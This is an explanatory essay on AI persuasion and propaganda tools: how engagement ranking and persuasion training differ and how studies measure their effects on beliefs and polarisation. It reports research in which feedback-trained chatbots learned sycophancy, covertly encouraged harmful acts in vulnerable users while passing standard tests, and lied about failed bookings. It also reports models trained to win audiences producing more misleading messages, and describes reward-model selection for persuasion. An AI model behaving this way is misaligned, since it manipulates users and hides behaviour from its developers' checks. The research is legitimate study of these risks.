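# AI persuasion and propaganda tools: whether they would be built deliberately and how their effects can be measured

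## The difference between maximising attention and trying to persuade

AI systems influence what people believe in two broad ways. Some choose or write material to hold attention. The ranking system behind a social media feed, for instance, picks posts that users are likely to click on, watch or answer. Others argue for something, as when a company, party or government uses a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own) to make the case for a product, candidate or policy. Both kinds of system can change people's minds, and those people may be unable to tell which kind did it. The two kinds differ in their operators' aims, so evidence that a system changed opinions does not by itself show that anybody built it for propaganda.

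A persuasion tool is an AI system that somebody builds, trains or instructs to move people toward a belief or action the operator chooses. Engagement optimisation means choosing content or replies to maximise clicks, time spent, return visits or similar behaviour. The two partly overlap, since a feed that keeps people scrolling does in a sense persuade them to stay. The terms are still worth separating because an operator can want people to stay on a site without having a view on what they should think about taxes or vaccines.

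### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and polarisation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024, mostly from Google DeepMind) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the target can, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion, where a threat leaves the target no real choice. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, or instilling false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

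Propaganda is persuasion on an organised scale, and most scholarly definitions identify it by its purpose. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* reproduces Qualter's 1962 definition, which requires a deliberate attempt to form, control or alter the attitudes of other groups through communication. Jowett and O'Donnell, in a textbook chapter of the same name, connect that purpose with a balance of power that favours the propagandist. Some historians also count unintentional influence as propaganda, but by that definition almost any popular medium qualifies.

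Polarisation is a growing distance between groups, and it can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarisation is a widening gap in policy views. For example, supporters of two parties might give average answers of 40 and 60 out of 100 to a question about raising taxes, then 30 and 70 a year later. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between the groups, and it needs no change of opinion on any policy. Answers on tax might stay the same while each side's warmth toward the other side's voters falls from 40 to 20.

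El-Sayed and colleagues call the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, find the same difficulty in the selective use of facts. A chatbot might give a voter six true and relevant facts in favour of a policy and leave out four against it. The voter may reason correctly from what she was told and still end up with a lopsided picture. Citing evidence does not guarantee that persuasion is rational either. Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, point to an American work of scientific racism from 1896 that made its case with masses of statistics.

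Philosophers have tried to draw the line by defining manipulation better, but they have not yet agreed on a definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) reviews the main attempts. Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers subliminal messages but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices. Defining it as trickery has trouble with peer pressure, which can work without anyone believing anything false. Defining it as any non-rational influence would include dressing smartly for a job interview. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition is adequate.

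When a study of AI's effects measures a change in belief, the measurement does not show how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on manipulation, but calls its outcome "persuasive efficacy" because the changes it records may come from fair argument as well as manipulative cues.

The way a system influences people does not reveal its operator's aim either. A health ministry's chatbot that recommends vaccination using only sound evidence is a persuasion tool, because the ministry chose the belief it promotes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommender that maximises engagement might draw people into a long video series that they keep watching mainly because of the time they have already spent on it. Many people would call that manipulative,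 even though the operator has no belief to promote.

### One chatbot, two rewards

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training adjusts a model to increase. The model produces a reply, the training process computes a number for it (the reward), and an algorithm slightly alters the model's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour comes to reflect what the reward measures, even if the designers intended something else.

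Take a single chatbot that discusses politics with its users, and suppose its developer can choose between two rewards:

- Reward 1 = minutes the user spends talking
- Reward 2 = the user's support for policy X after the conversation, minus their support before it, on a scale from 0 to 100

Suppose also that the chatbot has two users and could adopt any of three styles. Ana begins at 30 and Ben at 70. The numbers below are invented.

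| Style of reply | Average minutes | Ana's support | Ben's support | Average change | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | 20 | 30 to 25 | 70 to 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Argue for X | 12 | 30 to 38 | 70 to 76 | +7 | 38 |
| Argue against X | 12 | 30 to 24 | 70 to 62 | −7 | 38 |

Training a system to maximise the minutes people spend using it favours agreeing with them. The gap between Ana's and Ben's support for X then grows from 40 to 50, while average support stays the same. Training it to increase support for X favours arguing for X. Both users then move in the same direction and, in this example, end up slightly closer together, so a persuasion tool need not polarise its users.

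Only the second reward depends on which way beliefs move. If we replace X with its opposite, a support score of 30 becomes 70, and every other score flips in the same way. The minutes stay the same, so the first reward doesn't change. But every change in support switches sign, so the second reward is now higher for the style that argues against X.

A chatbot rewarded only for the length of its conversations can still push users toward one view. If arguing for X kept people talking longest, perhaps because they enjoyed being provoked, training would settle on that style and push users toward X. The direction would depend on the audience's tastes and could change with them. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. By that definition, the chatbot can have an incentive to change beliefs when doing so prolongs conversations,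 without any incentive to spread belief in X for its own sake.

Something close to a reward for holding attention has existed for years. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that the developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text-message conversations between people.

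### Three cases, and where the intention lies

AI can change people's beliefs as a side effect of optimising for engagement, through a tool instructed to persuade, or through a tool trained to persuade. Burtell and Woodside use the term "AI persuasion" whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. This covers all three cases because they did not want to assume intent. The cases have to be distinguished, however, when asking who is responsible and whether anyone would build such a system on purpose.

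Operators use engagement optimisation to increase clicks or time spent, and any change in users' beliefs is a by-product. An operator who learns that a feed is hardening its users' views and leaves it running is still not aiming at those views, even though the effect is now foreseeable. It is disputed whether such a system manipulates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate or staying on the platform. It could arrive at methods that we would call manipulative if a person used them. Some philosophers argue that manipulation requires no intention, and others blame the designer for taking too little care. The technical difference between persuasion and engagement optimisation can be small. This algorithm is a persuasion tool if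 its target is votes for one candidate but not if its target is time on the platform, and the rest of the code could be identical.

The EU's AI Act partly avoids the dispute by prohibiting AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban originally covered only intended distortion, and the words about effect were added late. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, treat intent as sufficient but not necessary for that element of the ban. They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban and make some allowance for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

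An instructed tool is a general model that someone tells, usually in its prompt, to argue for one side. Nobody has trained it to change beliefs. Jones and Bergen explain that an instruction can be enough because the text models learn from contains a great deal of persuasion, and models also learn that persuasive writing tends to follow a request to persuade someone. Akbulut and colleagues built tools of this kind for their experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro by giving the model a hidden goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. One version of the prompt listed specific manipulative cues to use, while another left the method open but prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. In a case like this, whoever wrote the prompt intends the persuasion, and the company that made the model need not share that intention or know about it.

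A trained tool is a model whose training or selection rewards measured or predicted belief change. The second reward in the chatbot example produces one. So does a cruder procedure in which a campaign generates twenty messages, tests them on volunteers and keeps the three that shift opinion most. The developer shows an intention to persuade by choosing to reward belief change, but can leave the choice of belief until later by rewarding movement toward whichever side the prompt specifies. This produces a general-purpose persuasion tool, which another operator can direct toward a particular belief with a one-sentence prompt.

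Any of these systems could produce the same paragraph. To tell the systems apart, an investigator would need to see the prompt or the training signal, or get testimony from the people who chose them.

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew up an early list of what such systems might look like. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected gradual progress more than a sudden leap, and some of his entries, such as drugs that make people suggestible, have little to do with software. Four of them concern software and human audiences:

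- Analysers extend the focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests (trials of two versions of a message against each other) that campaigns already use to craft and target propaganda. If the campaign keeps the messages that change most minds, an analyser belongs with the trained tools, even when people write every word. If it keeps those with the most clicks, it is doing engagement optimisation.
- Feeds, which Kokotajlo called feeders, are the recommendation and search systems that control much of what people read. Engagement optimisation is their usual case. An owner who orders a feed to promote one party's posts has something much closer to an instructed tool.
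- Chatbots appear on the list as systems that a company first optimises for engagement, with Xiaoice as the model, and might later retrain to persuade people of chosen ideas. That would take them from engagement optimisation to trained tools. The experiments with Gemini show a cheaper path, in which a prompt replaces the retraining.
- Coaches never speak to the target. A person gives the coach the conversation so far, and whatever else they know about the target, and it advises on what to say next. A general model under such instructions is an instructed tool, and one that has learned from the outcomes of earlier conversations is a trained tool. Coaches are awkward to study, because the target may not know that any AI was involved.

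### How studies express an effect

To test whether a chatbot that argues for policy X changes minds, researchers randomly assign half the participants to talk to it and the other half, the control group, to do something else. If participants chose for themselves, the comparison would partly measure who was already coming to support X. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from talking to the chatbot.

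If average support rises from 50 to 56 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. The result depends heavily on what the control group does. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, everyone first rated a belief from 0 to 100. The treatment groups then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, while the control group turned over information cards that also leaned to one side. That comparison measures how much more effect a one-sided conversation has than one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably seem more persuasive if the control group read nothing on the topic.

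Points on a 0 to 100 scale are easy to confuse with percentage points, which measure the difference between two shares. If 40 per cent of the control group and 44 per cent of the treatment group support X, the effect is 4 percentage points, or a relative rise of one tenth. If support means an answer above 50 on the scale, moving everybody from 20 to 24 adds no supporters, while moving everybody from 48 to 52 makes them all supporters, even though the average rises by four points in both cases.

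To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually convert effects to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread around their average. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a four-point effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 SD, which can be compared with an effect from a study that used a seven-point scale. But the converted effect also depends on how much people's answers differ. Among people who already think much alike, the SD might be only 10, and the same four-point change would be 0.4 SD.

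These figures are usually averages, and an average can hide polarisation completely. When the chatbot agreed with its users, Ana's score fell by five points and Ben's rose by five, so the average change was zero. A study would have detected the widening gap between them only if it had tracked the two sides separately.

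## How maximising engagement can polarise people without anyone intending it

Ana's and Ben's views moved apart because the chatbot in the example learned that agreement kept people talking. A social media feed can polarise people in a different way. It mostly arranges what other people have written, so it influences opinion by choosing which posts to put near the top.

### How a feed ranks posts

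When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, the ranking system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this particular person is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

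score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on for every action

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that most major platforms score posts by weighting the probabilities that a user will take various actions, though Twitter was the first to publish its formula, in 2023. A model learns the probabilities from records of what users did, and the company chooses the weights. Unwelcome actions, such as reports, have negative weights.

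*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through that code, counts about sixty predictions for each post and gives the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 5, copying the link as 20 and a report as −234. The table applies those four weights, with invented probabilities, to two posts that compete for the same viewer's attention. One explains a tax bill, and the other attacks the party that the viewer opposes.

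| Action | Weight | Explainer: probability | Explainer: points | Attack: probability | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.117 | | 0.226 |

The attack scores much higher than the explainer, even though the viewer is less likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. Most of the difference comes from replies, and an angry reply adds as many points as a friendly one. The explainer would score higher only if the chance of the viewer reporting the attack rose to about 0.09 per cent.

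This calculation does not refer to politics, but it can still increase hostility on both sides. For a viewer from the other party, an attack on the opposite target could outscore the alternatives by the same margin, and the two viewers would then see mirror-image feeds.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's responses, and that the formula doesn't count likes or reports a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel out 468 likes, a claim that spread after people divided 234, the size of the weight on reports, by 0.5, the weight on likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all. The sum is then adjusted further. For example, posts from strangers keep only 75 per cent of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent.

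A company can also respond to a side effect it dislikes by changing the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on a release from late 2026, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. It also reports that X had begun to label posts that push people to reply, so that predicted replies to them would earn no points. Mick could not confirm that this last change was live, because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

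### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

The example assumed that the attack would draw more replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined what a real ranking system favours by auditing Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, roughly what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. This comparison separates the ranking's effect from the user's choice of accounts, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system.

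Engagement ranking selected tweets that were 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the side their author opposed, whether or not the reader was on that side. The selected tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and the political ones 0.75 SD more. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the opposing political side and 0.08 SD better about their own.

Participants' ratings only partly support the defence that the platform was giving people what they wanted. They rated the engagement feed 0.06 SD higher overall than the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter ranked tweets by users' behaviour rather than their stated preferences, and its internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks by engagement.

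Ranking posts by what users say they want would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they could not show what a platform might achieve by choosing from all its posts.

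The audit measured how people felt immediately after each tweet. Irritation at the other party may fade by the next day, so measuring the effect on lasting attitudes requires a field experiment, which randomly assigns treatments to people during their ordinary activity.

### Experiments on attitudes

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed the amount of hostile political content in people's own X feeds. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. Participants used X as usual for three days, and then a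 browser extension rearranged the treatment groups' feeds for a week.

Two experiments ran in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 before and after.

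Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small, but the fact that the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts supports the finding. The researchers compare each effect to roughly three years' change in American affective polarisation. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they changed their answers because they had guessed what the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed while people scrolled, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

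Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the worked example. A ranking system could therefore amplify hostility mainly by amplifying politics in general, because about a third of the political posts that participants saw before the treatment were hostile. The experiment also detected no significant loss of engagement when hostile posts were ranked lower, although it was too small to rule out a modest one.

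Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X was using, whereas Piccardi and colleagues had designed their own. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The figures below are intent-to-treat effects, meaning the average effect of being assigned to a feed, whether or not the person kept using it.

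| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All attitudes to policy and current events combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
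| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on moved political views to the right. All the effects in that column except the last were statistically significant, while none in the other column were. 25 per cent of the people who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm did not make people like the other party any less.

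### Why some experiments found changes and others did not

For several years, the best-known evidence on how feeds affect politics came from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. In one, they replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Participants used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

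Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for why the Meta experiment found no change in attitudes. The experiment switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it, and doing the same on X did not change attitudes either. Part of the reason may be that an algorithm can influence whom people follow, and turning it off would not undo this. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and those accounts kept appearing when the feed was chronological. By the end, this group's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

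The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully confirm it. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may have differed from everyone else in ways that made them easier to influence. On average, they were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

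The treatments also differed. Swapping one feed for another changes many things at once. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists, more entertainment and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. The effects of such changes might partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, which they had reason to think would polarise people, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect.

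Researchers also have to choose which attitudes to measure. Opinions about a current investigation or war can shift within weeks because many people hold them weakly. Party loyalty and dislike of opponents are usually more stable. But Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party in a week, which suggests that the right kind of content can shift these attitudes too. Nobody has established whether X's own ranking adds enough of that content, compared with a chronological feed, to have the same effect.

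All these experiments assign individuals to different feeds, but the posts in those feeds come from the same population. If engagement ranking rewards hostile writing, people may learn to write more of it, and it will then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own audit. Comparing the two feeds would miss this harm because it would affect both. The effect may be weak, but measuring it would require changing the feed for whole communities.

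### The same mechanism in chatbots

A chatbot writes its own material, so rewarding it for users' reactions can change what it tells them. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, instead of the time users spend chatting, but neither reward specifies a belief for the chatbot to promote.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, they collected conversations and adjusted the model toward replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones. The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of the tests.

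In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly with any stance, however extreme, so people with opposing views would each have been told they were right. Flattering people or telling them what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit violence. The researchers arranged for only 2 per cent of users to reward such encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training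 data helped in some settings but could backfire. In a ticket-booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people would give them. The researchers also measured only the model's replies, not anyone's beliefs.

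In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". According to its later statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

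The company's review process shows how such a problem can reach users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, which was part of why OpenAI went ahead. But the trial measured users' approval, much the same thing that had gone wrong in training. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

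OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so the sycophantic update is good evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour the developer opposes. The evidence that ratings were the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and thought that changes to memory and newer data might also have contributed. OpenAI reported no measurements of how the update affected users' political views.

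Competition for an audience can create a related problem, even when the developer tells the model to stick to the facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a version they called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

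Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or news article. The table gives the results for text feedback. The audience gain is the win rate of the trained model's messages against the untrained model's, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Audience gain | False or misleading messages, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% |
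| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Five of the six rates rose. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common in both models. One trained model, given a news report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing, wrote a post that gave the number as 80. El and Zou highlight a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, which is accurate for Qwen but amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Llama became more truthful at the same task while also gaining audience, so a model can become more popular without becoming less truthful.

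Another limitation is that the audiences were simulated. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), but they did not run a similar test for campaign statements or social media posts.

A model trained to win customers or voters is deliberately trained to persuade, and only its falsehoods are a by-product. In the social media task, where the model is trained to maximise engagement, the persuasion may also be a by-product. The same training run can therefore have both intended and unintended effects, which need separate evidence.

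### A test for telling a side effect from steering

If researchers have measured people's views before and after they used a system, but can't see how it was trained, it is useful to track both the average view and the gap between the two sides. For example, if two users start at 30 and 70 out of 100, their average is 50 and the gap is 40.

| What happens | First user | Second user | Change in mean | Change in gap |
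|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system reinforces prior views | 30 to 26 | 70 to 74 | 0 | +8 |
| The system steers both users upward | 30 to 34 | 70 to 74 | +4 | 0 |
| Only the second user moves upward | 30 to 30 | 70 to 78 | +4 | +8 |

Real results will often be a mixture, but the mean and the gap together describe any mixture. If the mean changes by *m* and the gap by *g*, the lower user has moved by *m* − *g*/2 and the upper user by *m* + *g*/2. In the last row, *m* is 4 and *g* is 8, so the lower user has not moved and the upper user has moved by 8.

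In a study with many people, researchers would sort participants into two sides by their initial views and subtract the changes in a control group. The control group is especially important for measuring the gap between the two sides, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, which can shrink the gap without any persuasion.

The X experiment looks more like steering than reinforcement by this test, because average views moved to the right. But the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to check this reliably. If that pattern is real, it resembles the last row of the table, because the gap in policy views between the parties would have grown even though their dislike of each other did not.

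Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more common and liberal ones about 3 per cent more common. An engagement formula could produce that tilt with no political instruction if conservative posts drew more replies and shares, so the experiment doesn't show that anybody at X set out to move people to the right. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. This makes an unintended tilt more plausible, but it doesn't rule out deliberate changes later. The experiment began more than six months after Musk's takeover and was not designed to distinguish a deliberate tilt from an unintended one.

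An unchanged mean also doesn't prove that the polarisation was unintended. An operator who wanted to divide a country might deliberately produce the first row of the table by sending each side material that hardened its views.

A more direct check would compare liberal and conservative posts with the same predicted engagement for the same viewer. If one group consistently ranked higher, something other than engagement would have to be affecting the ranking, perhaps a filter or a special boost. Researchers would need access to the predictions and the full ranking process. For a chatbot, altered instructions, such as those given to Grok from Musk's company xAI, are better evidence of intent than any shift in its users' opinions could be.

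## How a language model is made more persuasive

An operator can instruct a language model to persuade just by writing a prompt. Training a model to persuade also requires information about which arguments have changed minds, and a procedure that favours similar arguments. Operators can do both, so a fair test of what training adds has to give the trained and untrained models the same instructions.

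*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. It compares four things an operator can change: the model's training, its instructions, its size and the information it has about the person being persuaded.

### Three experiments in Britain

Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran three online survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a paid-research platform. Participants rated some statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, exchanged messages with a model and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns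 and nine minutes.

The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The researchers instructed every model to argue for an assigned position. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as health care, housing and national security.

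The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts responses, and many people took part more than once, so a correction in February 2026 separates the two. According to the study's supplement, 42,357 individuals took part. The effects the paper reports in "percentage points" are points on the 0 to 100 scale.

### Reward modelling

Post-training is any training a language model receives after it has learned from general text. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion.

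One method was to train models to imitate the writing in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other method was reward modelling, which uses a second model to score replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would turn out to be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the second model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model's own parameters did not change, but the system is still a trained tool because it selects replies for their predicted effect on belief.

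How much this selection can achieve depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the judge can tell them apart. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 SD above the typical draft. A judge whose scores are only partly accurate gets a fraction of that:

expected gain = correlation between scores and true effects × 1.63 × SD of the true effects

Suppose the drafts' effects have an SD of 1 point and the correlation is 0.3. The gain for that turn is then 0.3 × 1.63 × 1, or about half a point. If the drafts are nearly alike, with an SD of 0.2 points, the gain falls to about a tenth of a point. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning may explain the pattern in the real results.

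The table shows how far conversations with two open models, which anyone can download and modify, moved people's views compared with the control group.

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward modelling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

The study's best-known figure, that post-training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, comes from the top row of the table, where the effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The gain for the larger Llama was 28 per cent. Imitation added an average of only 0.26 points across the two models, which could easily be chance.

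Reward modelling did much less for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, adding 0.63 points on average to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the judge less to choose between. They also think their method understates what reward modelling can do, because all the drafts at any turn followed the same instructions. The judge would have more variety if it could choose between, for example, a story and a list of statistics.

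With the judge's help, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. However, the judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so somebody trying to avoid OpenAI would need an open model that could judge equally well.

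### Instructions, size and personal data

The next table compares the methods. "Before" is the effect on people's views without the method, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Before | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, small Llama | 5.9 | +3.0 | 51% |
| Reward modelling, average commercial model | 9.8 | +0.6 | 6% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 | 27% |
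| Ten times more computation in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | +1.6 | 15% |
| Giving the model data about the person | 8.5 | +0.4 | 5% |

To measure the effect of instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. The basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Several techniques that work for human campaigners did not help. Storytelling made no difference. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which means drawing out someone's views before arguing. People may respond differently to a story or a sympathetic question when it comes from a machine, so these results don't show that the techniques are weak in general.

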